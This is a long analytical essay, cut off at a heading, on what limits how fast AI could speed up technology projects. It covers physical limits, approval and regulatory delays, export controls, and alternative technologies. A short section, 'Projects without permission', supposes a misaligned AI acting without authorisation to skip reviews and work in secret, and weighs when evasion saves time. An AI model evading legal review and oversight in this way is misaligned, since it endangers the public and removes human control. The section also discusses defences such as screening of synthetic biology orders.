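Forethought estimates the initial doubling time in two ways, assuming today's physical technology and abundant AI to control it. American manufacturing uses physical capital worth about twice what it produces in a year, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Better management by AI might cut that to one year or less. The second estimate starts from a $100,000 humanoid robot that runs day and night and does $240,000 worth of work a year. The robot would pay for itself in five months, but doubling that fast would mean building new factories in weeks instead of one to two years. After allowing for this and for cheaper cognitive work, Forethought again gets about a year. It calls the research rough, and in one place gives the doubling time as "a few years".

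The pace could then increase as robots become cheaper to make. Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and that number initially doubles in a year, the first nine doublings take 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 5.25 years and the next takes six and a half weeks. If the growth rate doubles after every five, reaching the same pace takes 8.75 years. This assumes that factories and all other equipment improve as readily as the robots, which Forethought calls a big uncertainty.

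Forethought bases its estimate of the fastest possible pace on animals. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so it takes days or weeks as the shortest doubling time for robots. Epoch AI accepts such cases as proof that physical things can double quickly, but considers them weak evidence about industry because there is no obvious rule for choosing the right organism. Another problem is that a laboratory rat eats food that farmers have already grown, while an industrial system has to mine, refine and shape everything it is made of. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* proposes growing insect-like tissue in bulk and turning it into robots, which would avoid some supply chains, but nobody knows how to do this.

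### Binder's minimal solar power system

Binder's estimate is better evidence because it starts from a design. He asks how quickly a solar power system could produce the energy needed to build another one. His panel is a plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over soil, with two light-absorbing layers half a micrometre thick. Steel staples hold it to the ground. The panel lasts one year instead of twenty-five, which matters little because most of the equipment in a fast-growing system is new anyway. The system also includes iron-air batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line.

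Building all this takes 0.90 megajoules for each watt of average output, with 0.15 going to the panel, 0.57 to cables and converters, and 0.17 to storage. One watt is one joule per second, so

payback time = 900,000 joules ÷ 1 joule per second = 900,000 seconds,

or 10.4 days. Today's silicon panels take about a year. The laws of thermodynamics set a minimum energy for making each material, and at that minimum the payback time would be 3.4 days. The 10.4 days are therefore a floor for this design at today's energy costs for materials, and nature would permit less.

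The factories need energy too, and in a fast-growing system each factory has had little time to repay it. If capacity grows at a rate g per day, the average factory is only 1/g days old. Binder adds up the energy in all 36 kinds of plant and gets

g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1.

The solution is g = 0.054 per day, so capacity doubles in 13 days. Allowing for the time to process materials and build the plants raises this to 16 days. The doubling time ranges from 9 to 23 days across four versions of the design, with and without storage and the long line. Today's heavier factories would raise the 13 days to 32.

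These are lower limits on the doubling time, and they depend on generous assumptions. Binder assumes plenty of capable robots, factories close together, deliveries exactly when needed and decades of engineering advances. Nobody yet makes the panel's light-absorbing layers at scale, and researchers have tested one battery ingredient for only hundreds of hours instead of a year. Even with twelve days of waiting at every link in the supply chain, the doubling time would still be about a month or less.

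The calculation's bigger gap is that it leaves out robots, vehicles and silicon chips. Binder says these need longer supply chains and could limit growth more than energy does, but are harder to analyse from first principles. His own design needs silicon switches, so it still depends on chip factories. The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. That seems a fair reading of the solar estimate.

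### The first machines and the raw materials

Someone also has to build the first of these systems with today's machines. Binder models this in part 2 of his series, using tables of what each American industry buys from the others. He assumes robots have just become able to do all the work using present methods. Output of machinery and metals could then double within months, but electricity and other utilities would take 2.4 years to double even if factories ran day and night and new ones started producing immediately. Realistic construction delays raise this to about four years. The next doubling would take roughly two years, because by then the economy would make far more of the equipment that growth requires.

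*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that the same tables give a doubling time of about a year for a mature automated economy, or well under two years with construction delays. The process would therefore start on a timescale of years and reach the weeks in the solar estimate only at the end. A technology project that begins soon after AI becomes capable would mostly take place during the slower early period.

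Binder doesn't expect minerals to stop this growth, since mining is only about 1 percent of output and even large cost increases would do little harm. The exception is oil, because he thinks cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. One possible solution, raised in the discussion below *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, is to make oil from coal and gas. Companies already do this commercially, but they would have to do it on a much larger scale.

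A small share of output can still cause a long wait. New mines commonly take more than ten years from discovery to production, although exploration, finance and permits account for much of that time. Binder's tables of materials show that reserves can be ample while production is slow. A solar system producing 18 terawatts, roughly the rate at which the world uses energy now, would need 15.9 million tonnes of copper, or about eight months of the world's mine production. It would also need 1.6 million tonnes of iodine. Known reserves are about four times that, but the world produces only around 30,000 tonnes a year, so producing enough would take some 50 years at today's rate. Seawater contains far more iodine, at a higher cost, and a different panel might not need any. Either way, someone has to build the new supply before solar can reach that scale.

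### How long each floor lasts

| What sets the time | First AI-led projects | After industry has expanded |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction rates, slow heating, cell division | Holds | Holds as long as the process stays the same |
| Machine deliveries | Holds, except for buyers who can jump the queue | Falls as new machine makers start work |
| Skilled trades | Partly holds, since planning and money help | Falls if robots can do the work |
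| Raw materials | Existing supply may cover one small project | Can bind harder until new mines and refineries open |

Suppose the 30 months of building and starting production in the invented project include 12 months waiting for machines, 12 installing them and 6 starting up. One month of the start-up is spent slowly heating a furnace. In an early AI-led project, better planning might halve the installation and start-up times, but the machines would arrive no sooner. The total would be 12 + 6 + 3 = 21 months, a speed-up of 1.4. If a later project could get its machines in a month, install them in another and start up in six weeks, it would need three and a half months, a speed-up of 8.6. Heating the furnace would still take a month, so its share of the stage would rise from 3 percent to 29 percent. The speed-up of 8.6 applies only to projects that start after someone has multiplied machine-making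 capacity, which, like rebuilding Trammell's robot factory, is a project with its own stages.

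## Approvals, laws and other institutional stages

The last stage of the invented ten-year project is 18 months of approval. The wait depends on how long the decision-makers take, under rules that other people could change, so it has no natural minimum, unlike the time needed to plate copper or grow cells. Similar waits occur within other stages. A trial can't enrol anyone until a hospital signs a contract, and an engineer can't order a machine until somebody releases the money.

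Blekhman lists many institutional delays in biomedical research. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, and most proposals need years of revision and resubmission. Ethics boards must approve work on people, and other committees approve work on animals and dangerous microbes. Universities' lawyers negotiate over who may use data and biological samples. Visas for foreign researchers can take months or years. The table groups these delays with some that matter more outside universities.

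| Wait | Who can shorten it | How far better analysis helps |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics, safety and product review | Review boards, regulators, lawmakers | Speeds up writing and reading the application, but not a period fixed by law |
| Consent | The people asked | Helps to find and inform them, but they still have to decide |
| Funding rounds | Funders | Helps to write and judge proposals, but an annual round stays annual |
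| Procurement | Buyers, and lawmakers for public bodies | Helps to compare offers, but not with minimum periods for bidding |
| Agreements on data and samples | The owners and their lawyers | Helps a lot if both sides use it |
| Liability | Lawmakers, courts, insurers | Makes a risk easier to price, but somebody still has to accept it |
| Adoption by users | Users, employers, professional bodies | Makes products easier to use, but people still have to change how they work |

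Adoption counts towards a project's duration only if the goal includes widespread use. For example, it affects when most patients will receive a drug but not when the drug first succeeds in a trial. Adoption can also delay development itself. Narayanan argues in slides for the World Bank that AI products increasingly have to improve by being used, and gives self-driving cars, which took decades, as an example.

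Approval times usually include both gathering evidence and getting permission. Duraisamy treats verification, safety certification and regulation as one type of bottleneck, and thinks AI could speed up some parts of it. A forecaster should separate the time spent on evidence from the time spent on permission. A careful aircraft maker would test a prototype for many hours even if no regulator required it, so abolishing the regulator would save only the time beyond that testing.

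Suppose the 18 months of approval in the invented project consist of 3 months preparing the application, 9 of review, 4 answering the regulator's questions and 2 of public consultation fixed by law. If only the applicant uses AI, and cuts the preparation to half a month and the answers to one month, approval takes 12.5 months, a speed-up of 1.4. If the regulator's staff also use AI and finish their review in a month, approval takes 4.5 months, a speed-up of 4. If only the applicant uses AI and lawmakers respond to AI-designed products by requiring an extra six-month test, approval takes 18.5 months, slightly longer than before anyone used AI.

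AI can also lengthen a wait without any new rule, by increasing the number of applications. In the simplest model of a queue, where applications arrive at random and vary in difficulty, the average time from submission to decision is

W = 1/(μ − λ),

where λ is the number of applications that arrive each month and μ, which must be larger, is the number the board can review. A board that can review 10 a month and receives 8 takes half a month on average. If AI helps researchers submit 9.5 a month, the average rises to two months, and at 10 or more the backlog keeps growing. If AI also doubles the board's capacity, the same 9.5 applications take about three days each. Blekhman describes peer review as already overloaded and notes that AI makes papers cheaper to produce, so without help for reviewers that wait could easily get longer.

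### The case that institutions will stay slow

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because something limits the speed of every step between a new AI method and its widespread use. They looked at about 50 ways organisations use predictions to make decisions about people, such as estimating someone's risk of committing a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

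Safety is part of the reason organisations adopt AI slowly. The hospital software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. Kapoor and Narayanan expect better auditing to catch more errors like this, but think adoption will stay slow where mistakes are serious.

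Their main historical example is electricity. Nearly 40 years passed between Edison's first central power station and a clear effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. They learned how to do this by trial and error in many industries.

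These examples concern organisations adopting a new technology, not regulators approving one. They suggest that laboratories and firms may be slow to let AI lead their projects, and that users may be slow to adopt what those projects produce. They provide much less evidence about how long a regulator would take to review an AI-designed drug.

In a 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give air traffic control as an example of how hard it can be to reform an institution. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious. They also warn that competition can cancel out the gains from AI. If every grant applicant uses AI to write a better proposal, for instance, the funder still has the same amount of money to give.

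They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI becomes able to improve itself. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will probably gain this ability within 2 to 10 years, and that calculations about what AI can't do will then be irrelevant. This answers claims about AI's abilities better than it answers the point about air traffic control, where better technology has long been available and the harder part has been agreeing to install it.

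In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan argued that the US government finds ordinary policymaking so hard because, over decades, it has accumulated required procedures and veto points, where somebody can block a decision. As a result, people often see an order from the president or a federal department as the way out. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, institutional time will be hard to predict from averages, because a decision that needs many people's agreement may take years, while a single official can make another in a day.

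### Amodei's case for working around the limits

Dario Amodei set out the opposing view in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), which lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, constraints from humans, and physical laws. The human constraints include legal requirements for clinical trials, the behaviour of governments, and people's reluctance to change their habits. He thinks regulation or misplaced fear has greatly reduced the benefits of nuclear power and supersonic flight, and he expects an AI with good values to obey even inefficient laws.

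Amodei nevertheless expects most of these limits to weaken as intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors", although he considers physical laws absolute. AI might help improve the clinical trial system, help create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy, or develop laboratory methods that reduce the need for human trials. He guesses that biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, even if each drug takes about a year from start to finish, because researchers could work on many drugs at once.

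Companies already work around some rules by choosing where to operate. Many run their first human trials in Australia, where most such trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator.

Blekhman's best example also partly supports Amodei. Capable, a company in San Francisco, announced in 2026 that its laboratory could go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the laboratory's six parts is for AI drug design. To save time, the company built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its experimental protocols in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from reorganising the laboratory, not from the AI. That seems right, but it also means a laboratory can take approval off the critical path by getting permission once for a whole class of experiments.

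Blekhman accepts that institutions could move much faster, and wants funders to decide on proposals within four weeks and journals to publish within two weeks. The funding target is plausible. In April 2020 a private programme called Fast Grants promised COVID researchers a decision within 48 hours, though it gave away donors' money and had far fewer rules to follow than a public agency.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether institutions will change, and when. Blekhman thinks they must choose to change, and that no AI model will do it for them. Amodei thinks AI will help, but he leaves open how fast the changes will happen and in what order, which a forecaster needs to know. His argument is a good reason to expect shorter waits eventually, but it's much less useful for a project that starts next year, because changing a law or building a new trial system also takes time.

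Forecasts of AI's abilities don't fill this gap. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, acknowledges that legal and regulatory constraints will matter greatly but leaves them out of its scope.

### Emergency authorisation of medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally approves a medicine only if its maker has provided substantial evidence that it works. Once the health secretary has declared an emergency, the FDA can authorise a medicine that may be effective if its likely benefits outweigh its risks and no adequate approved alternative is available. The government can also protect makers of emergency medicines from most lawsuits, so they do not have to wait for questions of liability to be settled.

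Pfizer applied for emergency authorisation of its COVID-19 vaccine on 20 November 2020 and received it three weeks later. Even a priority review for full approval normally takes about eight months. With a review of that length, the vaccine would have become available about 18 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, instead of 11. The faster review alone made the whole project about 1.7 times as fast.

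The FDA was also quick when it applied its ordinary standard of evidence, giving the same vaccine full approval in August 2021, about three months after Pfizer completed its application. This suggests that much of a normal review is spent waiting for busy people, although the FDA could not give every medicine the same priority. AI that helped its staff read applications might make the faster pace more common.

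Amodei says the COVID vaccines were approved in nine months and that two months would arguably have been right. Nine months is roughly the time from Moderna's first injection of a volunteer to its vaccine's authorisation. But much of the delay he objects to was spent finding out whether the vaccines worked, since the late-stage trials alone took 15 or 16 weeks to give their first results. Regulators could have met a two-month target only by accepting less evidence, such as antibody levels, or a different kind of trial, such as one that deliberately infects volunteers.

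Accepting less evidence can also lead a project to the wrong result sooner. In March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some hospital patients with COVID. It withdrew the authorisation in June, after further studies indicated the drug was unlikely to work. The authorisation came very quickly, but it wasn't a speed-up in the sense used here, because it didn't produce an effective treatment.

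Officials take the emergency route when they think waiting is more dangerous than making a mistake. They might think so for an AI-designed drug in a new pandemic, but they have little reason to for a slightly better airliner.

### The June 2026 export controls

Governments can also create new delays quickly. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals using its two most advanced AI models. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, presumably because it could not quickly tell which customers were foreign. The law firm called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality.

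*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that the order came amid concern that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced AI. In late June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, and on 30 June Anthropic said the government had lifted the controls. Access to Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

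The interruption lasted 19 days. For the hypothetical biomedical project of Hebenstreit and colleagues, that would be less than 2 percent of the original 36 months but about 17 percent of the 3.6 months it takes with advanced AI. An interruption of fixed length takes up a larger share of a faster project. These percentages are upper limits, because the team could switch to an older model or a competitor's, and cells already in the incubator would keep growing. Records of past projects are a poor guide to such delays, because a government could rarely take away most of a project's human researchers overnight.

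Three weeks before the June order, Kapoor and Narayanan described three features that make a government intervention extraordinary: it restricts an activity before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal rulemaking process. The order seems to have all three. Kapoor and Narayanan also warned that attempts to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands would become increasingly demanding, because competitors can match the best models within months.

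One short episode can't confirm that prediction, and the government lifted the restriction almost as quickly as it had imposed it. Kapoor and Narayanan's example of encryption shows that such rules can last much longer. The US government restricted exports of encryption software in the 1990s, and rolling back those restrictions took court rulings and executive action.

Past averages would not have predicted the three-week vaccine review or the June order. They are weak evidence that an institution will be either fast or slow. A forecaster will usually learn more by finding out who has to make each decision and whether those people fear delay or error more.

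### Governments in wartime

A government at war can skip or shorten most of these waits for its own projects. It can pay for work without a funding round, take land without the owner's consent, excuse its contractors from ordinary reviews and make suppliers serve it first. In the United States, the Defense Production Act gives the government that last power. Kapoor and Narayanan mention that the president can invoke the act alone, and officials used it to get materials to vaccine makers during Operation Warp Speed.

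These powers don't help every project. Putting one buyer at the front of a queue moves the others back, so a wartime government may slow civilian technologies while it speeds up weapons or vaccines. War also adds institutional delays, because staff need security clearances and secrecy keeps people from learning what colleagues have already found. Some scientists on the Manhattan Project complained that its rules against sharing information between groups held up the work.

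A forecaster who expects a wartime programme could therefore remove much of the 18 months of approval from the invented project, but should allow some time for security and keep any tests that the designers themselves need. A government that waives the safety review of a new engine still has to find out whether the engine runs.

### Projects without permission

An AI system acting without permission would skip reviews. Amodei excludes this case because he assumes the AI respects the law, but a forecast that covers misaligned or misused AI has to include it. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that attackers needn't wait for organisations to adopt AI.

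Such a project also couldn't openly raise money, rent a large site, hire specialists, advertise for trial volunteers or order machines from manufacturers who check their customers. It might have to buy through intermediaries in small quantities, and it would have nobody to call when a machine broke. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that even with AI's help, a biological attack would still require materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how that people don't usually write down. These limits would matter least for work that needs only computers, although the computers' owners could still notice the project and shut it down.

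Working in secret to avoid approval saves time only if secrecy delays the other stages by less than the approval would have taken. The invented project takes 120 months, 18 of them for approval, so it finishes later if secrecy slows the other 102 months of work by more than 18 percent. If AI has already cut the other stages to 30 months while approval still takes 18, secrecy saves time unless it slows the work by more than 60 percent. The incentive to evade slow approvals therefore grows as AI speeds up the other stages.

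Governments and suppliers can reduce that incentive by shortening reviews or by making secret work slower. Kapoor and Narayanan favour better screening of synthetic biology orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials. Both measures would hinder an unauthorised project, whether people or AI ran it.

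## Choosing a different technology for the same purpose

A team can also avoid a slow stage by reaching the same goal with a different technology. Suppose the invented ten-year project spends 2.5 years on its plant because no existing factory can make the product. If a different product would do the same job, and existing factories could make it after six months of changes, the project would need no new plant.

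This is a harder problem for transfer than faster experiments or quicker reviews. Someone who expects AI to speed up a stage still has to reckon with that stage's floor, but the floor doesn't matter to a project that skips the stage. If T₁ is the duration with the old technology, and T₂, T₃ and so on are the durations with others, a team that picks the quickest finishes in

T = min(T₁, T₂, T₃, …).

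Amdahl's law, applied to the old project, puts a lower limit on T₁ only. T can be shorter than that limit, and it won't be longer than T₁ as long as the old technology is still available and the team chooses correctly. To show that AI can't reach the goal in less than a given time, a forecaster needs to identify a stage that every technology would have to go through, usually because the goal requires it.

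A new technology has slow stages too. Suppose the alternative product is less well understood and needs an extra year of experiments. If AI cuts design time to zero, the old route takes seven years and the new one takes 4 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 6, so the maximum speed-up rises from 1.43 to 1.67. But if the factories make new customers wait two years after the experiments, the new route takes eight years and the team should keep the old one.

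### Messenger-RNA vaccines

Vaccine makers using older methods grow a virus and weaken or kill it, or produce one of its proteins in cells. A messenger-RNA vaccine carries instructions that the recipient's cells follow to make the protein. Gigafact, a fact-checking service, cites a professor of medicine who says skipping the production of viruses or proteins makes these vaccines faster to develop in the laboratory. The table combines the dates Moderna published for the early steps of its COVID-19 vaccine with the later milestones.

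| Step | Date in 2020 | Days since the virus's sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists in China publish the sequence | 11 January | 0 |
| Moderna and its partners settle the design | 13 January | 2 |
| Moderna completes the first batch for a trial | 7 February | 27 |
| Moderna ships the batch after testing it | 24 February | 44 |
| First volunteer receives an injection | 16 March | 65 |
| Late-stage trial begins | 27 July | 198 |
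| First late-stage results | 16 November | 310 |
| Emergency authorisation | 18 December | 342 |

How much time the new technology saved depends on the comparison. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, American government researchers took about 20 months to get from the virus's sequence to a first injection. But firms using older methods were also much faster in 2020. The Chinese company Sinovac began testing a killed-virus vaccine on 16 April, 96 days after the sequence appeared, and the American company Novavax began testing a protein vaccine in late May. Moderna started between one month and two and a half months before these rivals, which were working with the same urgency. The SARS vaccine also used genetic instructions, in the form of DNA, so using them doesn't by itself make a project quick.

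Practice probably mattered a good deal. Moderna noted that its coronavirus vaccine was its tenth vaccine against an infectious disease to enter a trial. A timeline by Flagship Pioneering, the investment firm that founded Moderna, lists 2019 results from trials of vaccines against pandemic influenza and cytomegalovirus, a common virus. In its regulatory file, Moderna describes a molecule of 4,101 units, of which 3,819 encode the coronavirus protein. The untranslated stretches on either side followed the company's existing recipe. That recipe and the earlier research on related viruses let Moderna settle the design in two days.

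Human trials took most of the remaining time. The first trial enrolled 45 adults, and Moderna reported in July that the second had enrolled 600. Both had enrolled their participants before the much larger late-stage trial began. The 277 days from the first injection to authorisation made up 81 percent of the project's 342 days. If design, manufacture and delivery had taken no time, the project would have been only 342/277, or 1.23, times as fast.

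The project would have taken 373 days if the same trials had started on Sinovac's date, and nearly 900 days if they had started after 20 months. The new technology therefore made the whole project 1.1 times as fast by the first comparison and 2.6 times as fast by the second. The trials were still necessary because the goal was a vaccine that officials knew would protect people, and they would have wanted that evidence for any vaccine.

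### Generators at data centres

Companies that build data centres have recently tried to escape a different kind of wait, for a connection to the electricity grid. The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) reports that a data centre takes one to two years to deliver, while a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. In Texas, connection requests from large users totalled 63 gigawatts (GW) in December 2024, 130 GW in April 2025 and over 230 GW in January 2026. Data centres accounted for around three-quarters of the 2024 figure. The state's record demand is 85 GW, so many of these projects will probably never go ahead, but grid operators still have to study the requests. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that grid constraints could delay about a fifth of the data-centre capacity planned worldwide by 2030.

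New power plants wait for similar studies. Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025) found that a typical American plant completed in 2024 had taken 55 months from its connection request to operation, compared with 36 months in 2015 and 22 in 2008. According to the American Public Power Association, the lab's figures for 2025 put the wait at more than five years.

Many developers have responded by planning their own power plants, mostly burning natural gas. *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas* (Marshall, 2026) reports an analysis in which 30 percent of planned data-centre capacity would use power that developers build themselves. Some developers treat these plants as temporary. The largest data centre so far to rely mainly on its own generators is in Tennessee. It installed over 400 megawatts (MW) of gas turbines in 2024 and 2025, then scaled them down when a 150 MW grid connection came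 online.

Powering a data centre with generators instead of the grid could save years. Suppose the building takes two years and the grid connection takes five, and the developer starts both at once. The data centre opens after five years, even if AI cuts the construction time to nothing. With generators that arrive within two years, it could open after two years, 2.5 times as fast, and faster construction could then bring the opening forward further. If the generators also took five years to arrive, switching to them would save no time.

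The wait for large turbines has grown to about that long. GE Vernova, one of the three biggest makers, had orders and reservations for 55 GW of turbines in mid-2025. The company reported a total of 83 GW at the end of the year, and Martucci (2026) reports 116 GW by mid-2026 in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. GE Vernova planned to have the capacity to make 20 GW a year by then, so the backlog is nearly six years of production at that rate. It was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. Other makers may be quicker. Penrod (2026) gives Siemens Energy's lead times as three years or more in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*.

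Data centres account for only part of the demand for turbines. The IEA traced about 10 percent of the 54 GW that American buyers ordered in 2025 directly to data centres. Utilities in states where data centres are numerous or growing quickly ordered some of the rest. Nearly 60 percent of the world's orders came from outside the United States. The IEA also thinks buyers ordered early because they feared a shortage. Manufacturers can't expand quickly, partly because few foundries can produce the special alloys and coatings that turbines need (Lightwave, *AI drives data center power investment surge says International Energy Agency*).

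Generators also add other stages besides delivery. Developers need permits and sometimes more pipeline capacity. They also need spare turbines, because any one turbine is available only 85 to 95 percent of the time. The IEA calculates that a 1 GW data centre needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators to match the reliability of the grid. Developers need batteries too, to cover sudden rises in demand. One group of AI computers raised its demand from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second, while a typical turbine derived from an aircraft engine takes about five minutes to reach full power after starting. The IEA concludes that generating power on site may not be faster than waiting for the grid.

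Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), at the research firm SemiAnalysis, disagree. They write that getting round the big makers' limits "proved far easier than many had feared", because smaller suppliers of engines and fuel cells stepped in. They expect that by 2028 more than half of the American data centres built each year will generate their own power. The IEA expects on-site gas projects to cover only 6 to 13 percent of the growth in American data-centre capacity to 2030.

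SemiAnalysis had predicted the rise of these suppliers a year earlier, so it was partly judging its own forecast. In February 2026, satellite images of sites planned to hold 50 GW of generators showed that 75 percent of that capacity was still in pre-construction, down from almost 90 percent a year before. The completed share had not grown. This supports the IEA's caution about how much developers will finish soon, but it is weaker evidence about 2028 because engines and fuel cells can arrive quickly once a site is ready.

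Robb (2026), in *AI Data Centers Turn to Industrial Boilers and Steam Turbines for Power*, describes developers switching to boilers and steam turbines because new gas turbine orders would not be delivered until 2032. By November 2026, other developers were looking for used gas turbines, according to *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026).

The turbine shortage may also ease. Latitude Media's *Is the gas turbine bottleneck solving itself* reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that annual supply of gas turbines and close substitutes will rise by over 80 percent by 2030. However, Penrod's *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* (2026) reports that Siemens Energy expects that high demand could last until 2035. The old route has also become a little faster. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026)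 found that American power projects entering operation in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5. A forecaster comparing the two routes therefore needs the waits that a project starting now would face, which may differ from past averages on both.

### What makes a new route shorter

In both cases, the new route removed some stages and added others. Two cases are too few to show how often the total falls, but they suggest some features to look for.

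| Feature | Why it saves time | When it stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| Small units | Makers can build many at once and deliver the first ones early | The task needs one large object, or the extra cost is too high |
| Cheap repetition | The team solved most of the problems on earlier versions | The new task differs where the earlier versions were alike |
| Existing supply chains | Factories, trained staff and parts are ready | Too many buyers switch at the same time |

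The IEA found that smaller generating units need less total reserve for the same reliability. One spare 300 MW turbine adds 30 percent to the capacity of a 1 GW plant, while a spare 50 MW turbine adds 5 percent, although a plant with many small turbines will usually have more of them out of action at once. The IEA assumed a cost of $2,500 per kilowatt for 50 MW turbines and $1,450 for 300 MW ones, so a developer who chooses small turbines to get power sooner may have to pay much more for it.

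Repetition helped Moderna because each new vaccine needed a new mRNA sequence but could be made in much the same way. It would help less with a vaccine that had to work differently, and it does not shorten clinical trials.

A supply chain that can serve one project quickly may not be able to serve a hundred. EconoTimes cites an estimate by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie of 110 GW of turbine orders at the end of 2025, when factories could make 60 to 70 GW a year. AI could make this problem worse if many firms ask similar systems how to avoid the same delay and all order the same machines within weeks of each other. A firm whose AI found a workaround nobody else had noticed would gain much more, at least until others copied it.

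### Estimating one technology at a time

In July 2026 Epoch AI proposed that researchers study such routes for particular technologies. Researchers would first define the technology concretely, for example as a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onwards at a large fraction of the speed of light. They would then state their assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they run, how much computing power each needs and what machines they can control. Finally, they would estimate how long those workers would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

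Epoch AI contrasts this with forecasts of economic growth. Even if world output rose a hundredfold, one could not tell from the total whether anyone had built an interstellar probe. The closest existing work is exploratory engineering, which works out in detail how to build something nobody can build yet. For example, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg combined a 1980s probe design with a procedure for taking planets apart, and argued that humanity could launch a project to colonise the reachable universe within decades. Epoch AI wants studies like this that state their assumptions about AI, and knew of only one public example, Binder's work on solar power.

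Its favourable precedents are Konstantin Tsiolkovsky on rockets and Arthur C. Clarke on satellites. In 1903 Tsiolkovsky argued that liquid-fuelled rockets could travel into space, 41 years before any rocket got there. He used the equation

change in speed = u × ln(m₀/m₁),

where u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the rocket's mass with fuel and m₁ its mass without. Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres per second. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the full rocket must weigh about 13 times as much as the empty one. With a gunpowder exhaust of about 1 kilometre per second, it would have to weigh roughly 73,000 times as much. These figures ignore air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb, but they show why the choice of fuel decided whether the plan was possible.

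In 1945, about 19 years before the first geostationary satellite, Clarke proposed placing three satellites above the equator to relay radio, television and telephone signals almost everywhere. Each would circle the Earth once a day and so stay over the same spot.

Epoch AI admits that it chose these examples to illustrate its point, and that the record might look much worse if we could see all the failed attempts. The examples also support finding a plausible engineering pathway, which Epoch AI says is the main task, better than they support the proposal's third step, which is to estimate a duration. Tsiolkovsky and Clarke showed that something was possible, but neither precedent tests an estimate of how long it would take, and a reader in 1903 could not have derived 41 years from Tsiolkovsky's equation.

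Clarke's plan gives another reason to be cautious about duration estimates. He imagined space stations whose crews would live on board and receive regular supplies by rocket. Engineers later did the same job with much smaller satellites and no crew. Even a careful estimate made in 1945 by adding up the stages of Clarke's plan would have included years of work that turned out to be unnecessary.

### Routes nobody has thought of

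That example supports those who say such estimates can't work for AI much more capable than people. They compare the forecaster to a chess beginner trying to predict a grandmaster's moves. The Manhattan Project's leaders backed several routes at once because they couldn't rank the ones they knew, and a forecaster has to allow for routes that no human has considered.

Epoch AI replies that forecasters can start by considering weaker AI. If a billion AI systems, each as good as the best human experts at almost every intellectual task, could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion smarter systems could too, even if nobody can predict how. This reasoning gives an upper limit on the time smarter systems would need. It doesn't give a lower limit, because even if expert-level AI were shown to need decades, smarter AI might find a quicker way. Epoch AI claims only that such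 a result would help people identify what they disagree about.

The objection has some force, because a team can ignore any route slower than the ones it knows. Discovering more routes can therefore reduce the shortest time but not increase it, apart from time lost on mistaken choices. For this reason, a forecast based only on known routes is more likely to be too long than too short. But our failure to list a route is no evidence that a short one exists. Someone who predicts a tenfold speed-up from an unknown technology needs some reason to expect it, such as a calculation showing that the slow stage takes far longer than its physical minimum and that the goal doesn't require that stage.

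A forecaster can also sometimes set a limit without knowing which methods a more capable designer would use. In Epoch AI's example of interstellar probes, no probe can reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, 4.2 light years away, in less than 4.2 years, because nothing can travel faster than light. No comparable law sets a minimum time for building and launching the first probe.

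## Aiming at more instead of finishing sooner

A team with abundant thought can keep the old schedule and aim for more designs, a better product or several technologies at once, instead of finishing sooner. Engineers made the same choice with the bigger computers that Gustafson described. Applied to technology projects, Gustafson's law describes how much more a team can achieve this way, even if no serial stage gets shorter.

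### A five-year programme

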